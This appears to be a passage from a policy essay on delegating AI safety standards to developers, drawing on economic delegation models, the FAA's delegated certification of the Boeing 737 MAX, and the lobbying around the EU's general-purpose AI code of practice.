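Free delegation beats guessing only while *b*² is less than 1/12, or *b* is below about 0.289. In *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, Dessein (2002) found more generally that a decision-maker should prefer delegating to consulting unless the conflict of interest is too large relative to the decision-maker's own uncertainty.

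With the best cap, delegation is better than guessing until *b* reaches 0.5. At that point the cap is 0.5 and the developer always wants a rule at least that lax, so the rule is 0.5 whatever the facts are. The regulator would have set the same rule by guessing.

A statute could cap developers' influence over AI safety standards by requiring at least ten attempts at each exercise in a cyberattack test, while leaving the choice of exercises to the developer. The developer's knowledge would still shape the test, but the developer couldn't weaken it by writing "one attempt" into an annex.

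The model applies equally to a large developer that wants a rule stricter than the right one to keep out smaller rivals. The regulator would then need to limit how strict the rule can be, and a cap on laxness would do nothing. A regulator therefore has to know which way the developer is biased, and people who fear weak rules and people who fear barriers to entry disagree partly about this.

### Caps, vetoes and menus

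As a safeguard, a regulator could let the developer propose a rule but keep the right to reject it. Dessein found that keeping a veto typically leaves the decision-maker worse off than full delegation, unless the conflict of interest is extreme. *The optimality of (stochastic) veto delegation* (2022) reports that later work strengthened this result.

A veto can backfire. Suppose the rule reverts to 0.5 if the regulator rejects a proposal, and θ is 0.55, so the developer wants 0.65. The regulator, knowing that *b* is 0.1, could infer θ from an honest proposal and would reject it because 0.5 is closer to 0.55. The developer therefore has a reason to propose 0.75, as though θ were 0.65. If the regulator believed this, it would accept, and the rule would be too lax by 0.2 rather than 0.1. A regulator who expected such exaggeration could no longer learn θ from the proposal. A cap avoids this problem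 because the regulator sets it beforehand, so the developer's proposal can't change it.

Dessein's result applies to a regulator whose only source of information is the developer. A regulator who could test the model before deciding would have much better grounds for using a veto.

A cap isn't always the best limit either. Jia (2026), in *Random Cap*, accepts that a cap is optimal when every value of θ is equally likely, but gives an example in which it isn't. In the terms used here, θ is either 0.5 or 1, with equal probability, and the regulator could let the developer choose between only those two rules. When θ is 0.5, the developer wants 0.6 and picks 0.5 as the nearer option. When θ is 1, it picks 1, so the rule is right in both cases. The best cap would let the developer choose 0.6 when θ is 0.5, for an average loss of 0.005. A regulator who knows what sorts of models exist could therefore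 write two or three complete test regimes and let each developer choose among them.

Regulators of new technology may not even know how likely each value of θ is. In *Delegation without Priors*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) consider a decision-maker in this position who wants to limit the worst possible loss. Guessing 0.5 could produce a loss of 0.25, while free delegation never produces a loss above *b*². If the regulator has to commit to one fixed set of permitted rules, free delegation is the best choice for any *b* up to 0.5, well above the earlier limit of 0.289. Knowing less therefore strengthens the case for delegation, at least for a regulator who wants to limit the worst possible loss.

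He and colleagues also show that some randomness reduces the worst-case loss further. Their best arrangement always permits a strict default, forbids anything slightly laxer and sometimes permits a range of much laxer rules whose limits are set at random. The gap stops a developer from choosing a rule slightly laxer than the default, and the laxer range is worth choosing only if the developer wants much more laxity. At *b* = 0.5 this cuts the worst-case loss from 0.25 to about 0.17, but at *b* = 0.1 the improvement is negligible. Jia, who also finds an advantage in random caps, acknowledges that literal lotteries over legal limits are uncommon. The gap would be easier to copy, since a standard could offer the full test or, for models that meet a demanding condition, a much lighter one, with nothing in between.

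### What the regulator's own expertise changes

So far the regulator has known nothing about the particular case. If its own staff could tell whether θ was above or below 0.5, its uncertainty would be half as wide. It would then choose 0.75 or 0.25, and its average loss would fall to 1/48, or about 0.021, a quarter of what it was.

Free delegation would then beat the regulator's own decision only while *b* was below 0.144, half the previous limit. A developer with a bias of 0.2 would draft better than the ignorant regulator but worse than the half-informed one. The capacity of government testing bodies, such as the AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, is therefore relevant to how much authority developers should have, as well as to the quality of the tests.

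The half-informed regulator should often still delegate, but within tighter limits. Because it knows which half of the scale θ is in, it could set a cap of 0.4 for the lower half or 0.9 for the upper half. With *b* at 0.1, the loss would fall from 0.0087 to 0.0073, and capped delegation would remain worthwhile until *b* reached 0.25. Government expertise therefore improves the limits on developers even when developers still write most of the text.

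Moreno de Barreda (2010), in *Cheap Talk With Two-Sided Private Information*, shows that a decision-maker's private information can make an expert's statements less informative. A regulator that only consults developers may therefore gain somewhat less than it expects from hiring specialists, if developers respond by telling it less.

### What the model leaves out

The model treats a rule that is too strict as just as bad as one that is too lax by the same amount. Many people who worry about AI would reject this, because a delay is usually easier to reverse than a catastrophe. If lax errors were four times as bad as strict ones, a regulator on its own would choose 0.33 rather than 0.5, and free delegation would beat that choice only while *b* was below 0.19. If they were a hundred times as bad, the limit would be about 0.05. The limit falls as lax errors get worse because every error under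 delegation is on the lax side. The best cap also becomes stricter. When *b* is 0.1 and lax errors are four times as bad, it falls from 0.9 to 0.8.

A second simplification is that the developer already knows θ, when in reality someone has to pay for research into what a model can do. *Delegated Expertise, Authority, and Communication* examines an expert who chooses what to find out, and finds that under delegation the expert learns which action is best for itself and takes it. An expert who only advises has some reason to investigate questions that are useful to both sides, because the decision-maker discounts advice based on self-serving research. A developer that writes its own cyberattack standard might study carefully how much each test costs, and much less carefully how much harm each test would prevent.

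The model also has only one developer, whereas a regulator could consult several. In Krishna and Morgan's *A model of expertise* (2001), a decision-maker hears from two experts in turn. Consulting both never helps if they are biased in the same direction, but it always helps if their biases are opposed, and in that case a debate with rebuttals may even bring out the whole truth.

A panel of three frontier developers who all want an easier test would therefore add little to what a regulator could learn from one of them, though an opponent with similar knowledge could add a lot. Such an opponent is hard to find, since campaigners for strict rules may have the opposite bias but can't inspect unreleased models. Developers sometimes oppose each other, for instance when a rule would hurt companies that publish their models' weights and help those that don't, and a regulator could learn from such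 disputes. It should expect to learn much less from developers when they all want the same thing. However, the result is about experts who know the same facts, and each AI developer knows most about its own models, so asking several could still uncover different problems.

The last major omission from the cheap-talk model, in which the developer can say anything, is evidence. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts this model with a line of research, begun by Grossman and Milgrom in 1981, in which people can withhold information but can't lie about it. Developers might be in that position with test logs if an outsider could verify them.

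When developers can publish verifiable evidence, a regulator can also learn from their silence. Suppose the regulator knows that each developer has run a test that shows how lax the rule should be. A developer with a reassuring result will publish it. The regulator then infers that the silent developers have worse results, so the one with the best result among them also publishes to avoid being grouped with the worst. If this continues, only the developer with the worst result has no reason to publish. The regulator learns nearly everything while keeping control of the rule, which largely removes the case for delegation.

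A regulator can draw conclusions from a developer's silence about a test only if it knows the test took place. If the developer can deny having run the test, the regulator learns nothing from its silence. Requiring developers to register tests before running them would help, as would giving outsiders a right to run their own. Even then, the officials who receive the evidence could hide it. The agency in Laffont and Tirole's model can do this, although it cannot forge evidence.

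### Close relationships in practice

American airlines, for example, supply information on a large scale to their regulator, the FAA. Since 1975 the FAA has waived penalties for airlines and staff who report safety problems, with exceptions such as criminal behaviour. In 2001 it guaranteed by regulation that it would not use the reports to punish anyone or release them under freedom of information law. Reiss cites an estimate that the reporting programmes have generated about 900,000 reports. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, said that such data are not available any other way.

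Reiss cites research by Russell Mills that connects the reports to the safety directives the FAA later issued, which suggests that the waiver does more than benefit airlines. Fatal accidents have also become much rarer since the 1960s, although Reiss says she can't attribute this to the reports, because so much else changed.

The FAA's closeness to airlines also did harm. In 2007 many Southwest Airlines planes violated an FAA safety directive, and some had fatigue cracks. An FAA inspector had apparently warned of cracks as early as 2003, but the FAA supervisor for Southwest had close ties to the airline's managers and nothing happened. FAA staff even warned Southwest about upcoming inspections. Reiss gives a worse example from the Minerals Management Service, which collected royalties from oil and gas companies. Government investigators found that its staff had accepted food, drink and lodging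 from the industry, against federal ethics rules.

Reiss uses "capture" to mean any extremely close relationship between a regulator and an industry. Her definition is broader than Carpenter and Moss's because it includes relationships that serve the public. She argues that closeness can help or harm, and that researchers should find out when it does each. She offers no new data on this question.

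The reporting programmes support only part of the information argument. Airlines told the FAA what had gone wrong, but the FAA wrote the directives. An AI regulator could similarly protect developers who report dangerous behaviour by their models without letting them decide what the standard requires in response. This would work well for facts that fit into a report, but less well for the practical judgment needed to design a test, which an engineer may be able to apply but not explain.

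### When the industry is too complex to follow

Weber (2012), in *Structural Regulation as Antidote to Complexity Capture*, argues that even honest regulators, who want no favours and don't mind confrontation, can end up serving an industry through what he calls complexity capture. Officials can process only so much information, and if markets become complex enough, officials rely on companies for what they need to know. Citizens already have trouble monitoring regulators, and regulators then have the same trouble monitoring the companies that inform them.

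Weber's examples come from banking after the crisis of 2008. The international capital rules known as Basel III continued to rely on banks and rating agencies to assess risk, because policymakers thought their assessments more accurate than any official formula. To protect the public from large banks, governments also began requiring those banks to write "living wills", their own plans for winding themselves up if they failed.

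In Wagner's information capture, companies overwhelm officials with technical material. Complexity capture can happen without this tactic because the subject itself is overwhelming. Weber thinks more detailed rules would not solve the problem, because officials who tried to anticipate everything without relying on the industry would write arbitrary rules and make the system even harder to understand.

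He prefers to simplify what the regulator has to oversee, for example by separating essential banking services from riskier business. Nolan McCarty describes the wider debate in *Complexity, capacity, and capture* (2013). Some reformers wanted to break up large banks or restrict their activities, others wanted the government to leave the structure of finance alone, and a middle group wanted stronger regulators. The middle group appears to have won with the Dodd-Frank reforms.

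A structural rule for AI might forbid companies to connect certain models to the control systems of power plants. An inspector could check compliance without knowing much about how the models work. In the model above, such a rule is attractive when the right answer doesn't depend much on θ. If it does, because some models could make power plants safer, a simple ban loses the benefit of what the developer knows. Weber's approach therefore works best as a reply to the information argument where the public loses little from a blunt rule.

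### Knowledge or access

Lobbyists should be subject experts if companies influence policy mainly because officials need their knowledge, and people with the right contacts if influence depends mainly on access. Marianne Bertrand, Matilde Bombardini and Francesco Trebbi (2014) tested these explanations on American federal lobbying in *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?* They found that when politicians moved to different congressional committees, lobbyists connected to them tended to change subjects too. A health policy expert would have little reason to start lobbying on defence because a senator had changed committees, but someone selling access to that senator would. Lobbyists earned some extra money for expertise, but considerably more for connections.

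In *Revolving Door Lobbyists*, Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen (2012) found that lobbyists who had worked in a US senator's office lost an average of 24% of their revenue when that senator left office. The departure did not change what the lobbyists knew about policy, so clients must have been paying for something else. It could have been favours, but it could also have been knowledge of what that senator wanted or a reputation for honesty with that office. Contacts may sometimes help good information reach someone willing to believe it.

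Both findings count against a simple version of the information argument, in which companies gain influence just by knowing more. They are weaker evidence about AI standards, because persuading a senator differs from writing a test protocol. A well-connected lobbyist who knew nothing about machine learning could arrange a meeting with the protocol's drafter but could not choose its exercises.

Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff argued in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006) that lobbyists mostly help legislators who already agree with them, by supplying research, political intelligence and labour. The help lets those legislators do more on the subjects the lobbyists care about, without changing anyone's mind. This would explain why companies spend so much time lobbying their allies, which is hard to understand if the aim of lobbying is to persuade.

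A similar subsidy could set the agenda for AI standards, even if every developer told the truth. If developers lent engineers to a government team writing cyberattack tests but offered no help with tests for manipulation of users, the team might produce an excellent standard for cyberattacks and never produce one for manipulation.

Studies of public comments bear more directly on how rules are drafted. In *A Bias Towards Business?*, Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee (2006) examined more than 30 rules from American federal agencies and nearly 1,700 comments on them. Agencies appeared to change their final rules to suit business commenters but not other groups. Wallach's objection to the study of transport rules applies here too, since businesses may simply have made better arguments.

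According to Tran and colleagues, early studies found little sign of disproportionate business influence, and recent computer analyses find at best weak links between what commenters request and what final rules contain. They also cite Alexander Love's study of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. When an agency cited a comment, it left the binding text unchanged about two-thirds of the time. Love argues that agencies acknowledge comments partly to protect themselves in court. A developer's name in an official document is therefore poor evidence that the developer influenced it.

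In Tran and colleagues' study of comments on AI rules, universities included 2.4 times as many citations as businesses in comments of the same length, civil society groups 2.3 times as many and governments 2.2 times as many. Businesses cited websites far more often than research. When they cited their own organisation's research, 64% of those citations were to preprints, which had not yet been peer reviewed, compared with 39% for universities.

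But regulators also value information that a count of citations misses. Tran and colleagues mention a survey of 115 former Environmental Protection Agency officials in which respondents valued comments that contained data and technical recommendations. An original test result would be data, but a citation count would leave it out.

Trade associations also included 1.7 times as many citations as individual businesses, with more references to law and government documents. Many of these associations represent the same businesses, so companies may be leaving part of the formal case to them. If so, counting only the companies' own comments understates what the industry supplies.

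## Boeing's delegated certification and the 737 MAX

In the United States, aircraft makers' own employees do most of the safety checking that the law assigns to the Federal Aviation Administration. The justification is that the makers know their products best and the FAA has too few engineers to check everything. Investigators know an unusual amount about how this worked for the Boeing 737 MAX because Congress obtained Boeing's internal records after two of the planes crashed.

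The FAA, not Boeing, writes the airworthiness rules. But a manufacturer decides much of what those rules mean in practice, because it writes the plans for showing that a design meets them and the safety assessments used as proof.

### How a maker certifies its own aircraft

Before an aircraft maker can sell a new design, it must show that the design complies with the FAA's rules, and the FAA must agree. Federal law lets the FAA appoint outsiders to make that finding on its behalf, which it has done for more than 50 years. It used to appoint individual engineers, many of them company employees, who dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. In 2005 it created the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), which took full effect in 2009. Under ODA, the FAA authorises a company, and an experienced company such as Boeing then appoints and manages the employees who act for the FAA.

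Boeing had about 1,500 of these authorized representatives, according to the House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Boeing paid and supervised them, and they dealt with the FAA's engineers through Boeing managers and advisers. The FAA accepted this partly because its experts had been receiving too many inquiries. It meant to delegate low-risk, well-understood designs and keep new or safety-critical ones.

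Congress encouraged wider delegation in 2012, when it told the FAA to work with industry on problems such as inconsistent interpretations of its rules. An FAA manager and a Boeing official who worked on the company's ODA co-chaired the committee that responded. Based on the committee's recommendations, the FAA delegated more authority to companies like Boeing.

In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification tasks to Boeing, or about a third. By November 2016, four months before final approval, it had delegated 79 of 91, or 87%. This wasn't unusual, as four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification work on their own aircraft in 2018. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had about 45 staff, including 24 engineers, only six of them senior. It had roughly one engineer for every 60 Boeing representatives, and the engineers also had their own certification work to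 do.

### What Boeing's engineers knew

In 2011 Boeing faced competition from a more fuel-efficient Airbus and decided to put larger engines on its 737 rather than design a new aircraft. The 737 sits low to the ground, so Boeing had to mount the engines further forward and higher. This changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. In one test manoeuvre that the FAA requires, pilots felt the control column slacken when it should have resisted smoothly.

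Boeing's solution was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that moved the horizontal stabilizer on the tail to push the nose down. Each aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS relied on only one at a time, so a single faulty sensor could activate it.

The House committee's staff found several warnings within Boeing. In one, from November 2012, a company test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation in a simulator and found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. Boeing cited the result in an internal document that it updated repeatedly between 2015 and 2018, but never reported it to the FAA because no rule specifically required it to.

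Boeing also wanted pilots of the previous 737 to be able to fly the MAX without simulator training, which would have cost airlines money. In 2013 a group of employees discussed how to describe MCAS. According to the minutes, if they emphasised that it was a new function, "there may be greater certification and training impact". They planned to keep using the name MCAS internally but describe it to outsiders as an addition to an older system called speed trim. A Boeing representative who was supposed to be acting for the FAA agreed to the plan.

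Boeing disputes the committee's account of this episode. It told the committee in 2020 that its staff had repeatedly disclosed MCAS to the FAA by name and described it as new. The committee accepts that Boeing gave the FAA information about MCAS, and that some of it used the word "new". Boeing and the committee disagree about whether the company gave enough detail, and to the right people, for the FAA to understand why MCAS mattered.

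On the morning of 30 March 2016, the MAX's senior managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS greater authority over the aircraft and let it activate at lower speeds. About three hours later, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked an FAA official for permission to remove MCAS from the flight crew manual. The official agreed without knowing about the redesign. The committee could not establish whether the pilot knew about it.

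More warnings followed that June, after a test pilot had trouble controlling the aircraft because MCAS kept reactivating. A representative raised the problem internally, but Boeing concluded that it broke no real requirement and made only minor adjustments. When an adviser to the representatives asked what would happen if the sensor data were faulty, a colleague replied that MCAS would shut down immediately, but it kept operating in both crashes.

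### What reached the FAA

The FAA's test pilots knew about the redesign because it affected tests they took part in, but they didn't tell their colleagues. Boeing didn't notify the FAA office that oversaw the company. That office and the one that set pilot training requirements learned of the redesign only after the first crash.

The FAA had originally kept the authority to approve two safety analyses that covered MCAS. In December 2016 it delegated approval of one to Boeing. In January 2017 it rejected a version of the other because of errors, and in the same response let Boeing approve the corrected version. It certified the aircraft on 8 March. During certification, 88 "issue papers" examined particular features of the MAX, but none specifically addressed MCAS.

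On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor on Lion Air flight 610 caused MCAS to push the nose down more than 20 times, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. The same aircraft had nearly crashed the day before, but an off-duty pilot in the cockpit told the crew which switches would cut power to the stabilizer. On 10 March 2019 another faulty sensor activated MCAS four times on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board.

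### Capture, ignorance or poor communication

The House committee's staff attributed the FAA's weak oversight to regulatory capture. Democratic staff wrote the report, and the committee's Republicans called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But Senate Commerce Committee staff, working under a Republican chairman, also criticised Boeing's relationship with the FAA. They concluded that Boeing had inappropriately influenced FAA simulator tests of pilots' reactions to an MCAS failure while the agency was deciding whether the MAX could return to service.

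Proving capture under Carpenter and Moss's test requires showing that Boeing intentionally moved policy away from the public interest. Accusations of capture usually lack internal records like the 2013 minutes, which show employees planning to avoid scrutiny and training. But if the FAA had already been willing to overlook the problem, Boeing would have had little reason to play it down. The minutes are therefore better evidence that Boeing misled the FAA than that it controlled the FAA.

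Other FAA decisions are better evidence of capture. FAA managers sided with Boeing against their own technical experts over rudder cables on the MAX and lightning protection on the 787. In an FAA survey, 56% of respondents from the aircraft certification service thought there was too much outside influence on the agency and that it affected safety. But only a quarter of the invited staff responded, and unhappy employees may have been more likely to respond.

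A lack of expertise doesn't seem to fully explain the FAA's failure, because it appears to have had people who could have recognised the problem but didn't have the right information or enough time. After the crashes, the FAA asked for a review by a panel of specialists from its own staff, NASA and foreign aviation authorities. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) found "an inadequate number of FAA specialists" on the MAX, as Insurance Journal (2019) reported, and found that those specialists knew too little about MCAS. The panel also thought that if technical staff had fully understood MCAS, they would probably have demanded an issue paper, which would probably have exposed the danger.

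Poor communication, including within Boeing, explains much of this. The MAX's chief project engineer approved MCAS without knowing that it relied on one sensor or could activate repeatedly. A 2021 audit by the Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the FAA significantly misunderstood MCAS even though Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. But poor communication can't be the whole explanation, because the 2013 plan was deliberate. Employees also had reasons to keep quiet. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who responded perceived potential "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

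Capture may help explain why the FAA delegated so much and tolerated these pressures, but the FAA failed over MCAS most directly because it depended on Boeing to say what was new. The FAA meant to review new and safety-critical features itself, which is the kind of limit on delegation that economic models recommend. Boeing's descriptions helped determine whether MCAS counted as one of those features. The company had put an earlier version of MCAS on a military tanker, but the international panel thought the differences were important enough that the FAA should have treated the MAX's version as new.

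### The case for delegation

Defenders of delegation can cite the safety record of American airlines, which had one passenger fatality in about 90 million flights between 2010 and 2018. Aviation authorities around the world also delegate, because manufacturers' employees know their products better than any inspector could. However, the safety record doesn't show that ODA itself is safe, because the FAA had delegated certification for decades before ODA, many of the aircraft in service were older designs, and the figures cover only American airlines, which excludes both MAX crashes.

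The staffing argument is stronger. Boeing's chief engineer on the 787 said the FAA's certification of the aircraft took 200,000 hours. If the 24 engineers in the Boeing office each worked 2,000 hours a year on nothing else, the same work would take them more than four years, and Boeing had several other aircraft programmes.

Direct attention from the FAA doesn't guarantee safety either. The agency recognised that the 787's lithium batteries were new and set nine special conditions for them. But it had to ground the aircraft in January 2013, less than two years after certification, after two incidents involving fire and smoke. Even if the FAA had examined MCAS closely, it could have missed something.

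But the government can use companies' expertise without giving companies so much control over the experts. A former Boeing engineer who had worked under both systems told The Seattle Times that engineers under the old one expected to lose their livelihoods if they didn't decide as the FAA would. He thought ODA had removed that check. The engineers had much the same technical knowledge under either system, but ODA changed who appointed them and whom they answered to.

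Enforcement also weakened. After 2015 the FAA increasingly responded to violations with counselling or training rather than fines. Enforcement actions by its aircraft certification office fell by 90% between 2012 and 2019, according to a Government Accountability Office evaluation that the House committee cites. Two of the committee's leaders, DeFazio and Larsen (2022), later complained that the FAA was reluctant even to consider civil enforcement over the MAX.

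### The 2020 law and its aftermath

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which kept delegation but changed its terms. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that can operate critical flight controls without a pilot's command, and how it might fail. For critical design features, the FAA must check a manufacturer's assumptions about human behaviour before it delegates approval. The FAA must also approve the individuals who carry out delegated work. They may contact the agency directly, and the law forbids companies to interfere with their work.

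These changes address specific failures in the MAX's certification. For example, a ten-second reaction in a simulator would be highly relevant when checking assumptions about pilots. But the law still depends on companies disclosing problems honestly and on the FAA having enough staff to understand the disclosures.

The FAA renewed Boeing's ODA for three years in 2025. That September, it also let Boeing resume issuing airworthiness certificates for some new MAX and 787 aircraft, with Boeing and FAA inspectors alternating weeks. The FAA had taken over this work for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. These certificates confirm that an individual aircraft is fit to fly and are separate from approval of a new design.

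The inspector general made 14 recommendations in the 2021 audit and still lists two as open. One is to update the rule on changes to existing designs so that it deals properly with new technology. The other is to require the office that let Boeing remove MCAS from the manual to document its approvals formally.

### What carries over to AI

An AI developer could repeat several of Boeing's mistakes. It might get a worrying result from an internal test that no rule requires it to report, or describe a new capability as a small extension of an old one. It might also give a model new tools or train it further after the safety assessment, as Boeing changed MCAS after its assessment. A standard could require developers to report all relevant tests and to repeat the assessment after any significant change. It could also let the employees who run the tests speak to the regulator without going through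 their managers.

In one respect, delegation is harder to justify for AI than for aircraft. Most parts of a new airliner resemble parts that engineers have used for decades, so the FAA can sensibly delegate routine checks and concentrate on what is new. Frontier models much more often have capabilities that are new and poorly understood. An AI regulator that delegated only well-understood matters would have less to delegate and would need more expertise of its own.

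Aviation also has agreed tests. Boeing added MCAS because the MAX did not meet a specific requirement about the feel of the controls, and an FAA pilot could check whether the software fixed this. For many dangerous AI capabilities, experts still disagree about what to measure and what score would be acceptable. A developer that certified its own model would therefore have more freedom to interpret the rules than Boeing had.

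When an airliner crashes, investigators can usually recover flight data and identify the systems involved. Boeing told airlines about MCAS within two weeks of the Lion Air crash. Harm from an AI model may be harder to trace, especially if it is spread across many users or if the developer controls the logs.

Finally, regulators can ground aircraft. The FAA let the MAX keep flying for more than four months after the first crash and grounded it three days after the second, only after China, the European Union, Canada and others had acted. An AI regulator with similar powers could order a developer to switch off a model running on its own servers, but it could not recall a model whose weights people had already downloaded.

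## The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI models

The European Union gave AI developers a smaller formal role than the FAA gave Boeing. Thirteen independent experts wrote its code of practice for general-purpose AI models in 2024 and 2025, and developers could only comment on the drafts. The drafts are public and the experts explained many of their changes, so readers can check what effect some of those comments had.

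### The code's place in the law

The EU's AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024. Part of it covers general-purpose models, which people can use for many tasks. Every company that provides such a model must document it and adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, with some exceptions for open-source models. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test these models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, with a two-year grace period for models already on the market, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

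The Act requires tests that follow "standardised protocols" reflecting the state of the art, but *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, 2024) found no standards governing such tests. The code had to supply much of the missing detail.

Signing the code is voluntary, but the European Commission, in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, offers signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty than companies get if they prove compliance in other ways. The code does not give signatories a presumption of conformity, which means that regulators assume a company complies unless something shows otherwise (Mishcon de Reya, *The General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*, 2025). The European Commission (2024) had told prospective participants that a formal European standard, once one existed, should provide that presumption. Signatories do expect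 lighter scrutiny and smaller fines, according to Bertuzzi (2025) in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*.

### How the experts wrote it

The AI Office, a new unit of the Commission, organised the work and chose the 13 chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. They included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the group on technical safeguards, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, who chaired the group on companies' internal governance. Many were academics. The AI Office selected all 13 partly for their independence, including a lack of financial interests in the outcome.

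Nearly 1,000 people joined the opening meeting in September 2024, and a public consultation received 427 submissions. The chairs published a first draft that November. A survey on it received 354 responses, and the chairs gave participants until 15 January 2025 to comment on a second draft. The third draft appeared on 11 March. The Commission missed the Act's 2 May deadline for the final version and published the code on 10 July. On 1 August, a day before the duties took effect, it confirmed the code as an adequate way to show compliance.

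The drafting schedule limits what readers can infer from the drafts. In the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the chairs warned that they might have left a passage unchanged because they hadn't got to it yet. An unchanged clause is therefore poor evidence that they rejected an objection to it. Since they published nothing between March and July, outsiders cannot trace the last round of changes step by step.

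### What model providers had that others lacked

The European Commission invited model providers to special workshops with the chairs at each stage of drafting, as well as to the general meetings. One of these workshops took place before the first draft.

Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, investigated the process using interviews and leaked lobbying papers. According to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, the provider workshops included 15 American companies, nearly half of those invited. About 350 other organisations were limited to the larger meetings. They submitted questions in advance through an app and voted on them, and the AI Office normally considered the ten most popular. Participants couldn't unmute themselves or type comments, though they could react with emojis. Several sources said that they never received minutes of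 the provider workshops, despite a commitment to share them. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft. One participant said officials told them at that stage that only minor changes were still possible.

Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, replied that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that all participants had the same opportunities through the same channels (Kroet, 2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). The second claim is hard to reconcile with the Commission's own announcement of special workshops.

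A better defence of the workshops came from Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain. He told the campaigners that the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, because the AI Act had not obliged the AI Office to include civil society at all. Google, by contrast, complained that other participants heavily outnumbered developers. The chairs also needed information that only developers could provide, such as how long a thorough test takes.

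None of this explains why the minutes weren't circulated. Protecting trade secrets is a weak reason, since the developers' competitors were in the same workshops. In Krishna and Morgan's model, debate between people with opposed interests can be very informative. The AI Office had brought such people in, but the campaigners among them couldn't rebut claims they hadn't heard.

The Commission also hired the consultancies Wavestone and Intellera and the think tank CEPS to support the drafting. Kroet (2025) reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that the campaign groups had prepared a complaint about them to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU bodies. Wavestone had won an award as a Microsoft partner, Intellera belonged to Accenture, which works with several large developers, and CEPS had Google, Meta and Microsoft among its paying members.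 Insiders said that the consultants prepared meetings and reviewed or summarised written comments. Summaries can omit inconvenient points, but the campaigners did not produce an example of this. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom they consulted, said that such ties were not automatically a conflict of interest.

Access may have become more unequal towards the end of the drafting process. In June 2025, Nemitz and Oueslati claimed in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Commission had given a few leading American companies privileged access at that stage. The American government had also written to the Commission to object to the code. Unequal access gave developers a good opportunity to influence the code, but whether they succeeded depends on what changed in the text.

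### The list of systemic risks

The code's list of systemic risks determines what every signatory with a highly capable model must look for. The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) had six entries:

- cyberattacks;
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
- loss of control over autonomous models;
- the use of models to automate AI research;
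- large-scale persuasion and manipulation;
- large-scale illegal discrimination.

The final code names four specific risks that signatories must always assess. It omits automated AI research and discrimination from that group.

In the second draft, the chairs reclassified AI research as a capability, explaining that capabilities are not risks in themselves. A signatory would consider whether its model could do AI research when analysing another risk, such as loss of control. The distinction is reasonable, but a company might conclude that its model posed little risk of escaping control and never separately examine what would happen if the model greatly accelerated the development of its successors.

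The change on discrimination was more contentious. Corporate Europe Observatory found that Google and Microsoft had used identical wording in their lobbying papers to argue that large-scale illegal discrimination should become an optional risk. In the third draft, the chairs moved discrimination to a list of risks for "potential consideration". A provider would have to assess it only if the risk was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's high-impact capabilities.

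The Act gives some support to this change, because it defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. One could argue that discrimination isn't specific to advanced AI, since a crude program for sorting job applications can discriminate on a large scale. But the same definition mentions negative effects on fundamental rights, which include freedom from discrimination. Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act, including Brando Benifei, who helped lead Parliament's work on it, wrote to the Commission in March 2025 to express "grave concern". According to ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025), they said the drafts were diluting the Act.

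This evidence comes unusually close to passing Carpenter and Moss's test for capture. The negotiators' letter gives an account of the public interest, although other readers of the Act could disagree with it. The drafts moved away from that account, and the lobbying papers show that two companies wanted that shift. The evidence does not prove that the companies caused it, because the chairs could have reached the same view from the definition alone.

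Google and Microsoft had sent these papers to national governments, whose representatives sit on the AI Board that would have to approve the code. If the papers did influence the text, the provider workshops may have had little to do with it. Inviting campaigners to the workshops would not have stopped companies from seeking influence through governments.

### External evaluation

The first draft required "sufficient" testing by independent experts, such as the AI Office or another qualified evaluator, before a model's release. The chairs asked when such testing would be unnecessary and who would count as qualified.

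The second draft required external assessment before release only in specified cases. If a company searched in good faith and found no qualified assessor, it could rely on its own tests and explain why. A company could also reject an assessor's conclusions if it recorded the disagreement in its report to the AI Office.

The chairs openly explained their compromise on external testing. Providers had told them that there were too few good evaluators, that external testing could be unnecessary and onerous, and that it might turn into a system of official approval before release. Other participants wanted strict, mandatory testing. The chairs said their compromise fitted their reading of a passage in the Act's preamble, which refers to external testing but doesn't require it in every case.

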